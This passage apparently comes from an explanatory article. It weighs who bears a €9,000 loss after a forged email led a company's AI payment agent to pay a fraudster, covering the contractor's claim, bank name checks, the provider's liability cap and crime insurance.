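The contractor has done the work, and the company still owes him €9,000 because sending money to a fraudster doesn't settle its debt to him. The company can't avoid paying him by blaming the agent or citing the provider's terms.

The company might have an argument if the forged email came from the contractor's account because he had been careless with his password. In 2018 a US appeals court ruled on a case in which a car dealer had sent about $736,000 to a hacker who had taken over the seller's email. The court held that the loss should fall on the side that was better placed to prevent the fraud, and sent the case back to establish the facts. On that approach, the contractor's carelessness would count against him, and the phone call would count against the company.

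Suppose the company pays him and looks for someone to share the loss. Its bank will probably say that the company authorised the transfer, because the finance manager released the batch. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account, and a bank that failed to do so might owe a refund. But business customers can opt out of this check for batch payments. If the company opted out, or the manager released the payment despite a warning, the company still bears the loss.

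The provider will point to the customer's duty to check what the agent does. If the customer can show a fault that this duty doesn't cover, it can claim up to the assumed cap of €2,400, but a lawyer could easily cost more than that.

That leaves insurance against crime. Suppose the company has a policy that covers payments made because of forged instructions, with the first €2,500 excluded. It would receive €6,500 if the insurer accepted the claim. But such policies often require that the fraudster deceived an employee, and here the forged email deceived the agent and the finance manager never saw it. The insurer could refuse to pay on that ground, so the company should check whether its policy covers the deception of an agent before it connects one to its ledger.

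The company therefore bears between €2,500 and the full €9,000, and its managers still have to decide what to do about the clerk and the finance manager. They can't fairly blame the finance manager if all they have is a record that she approved the batch.
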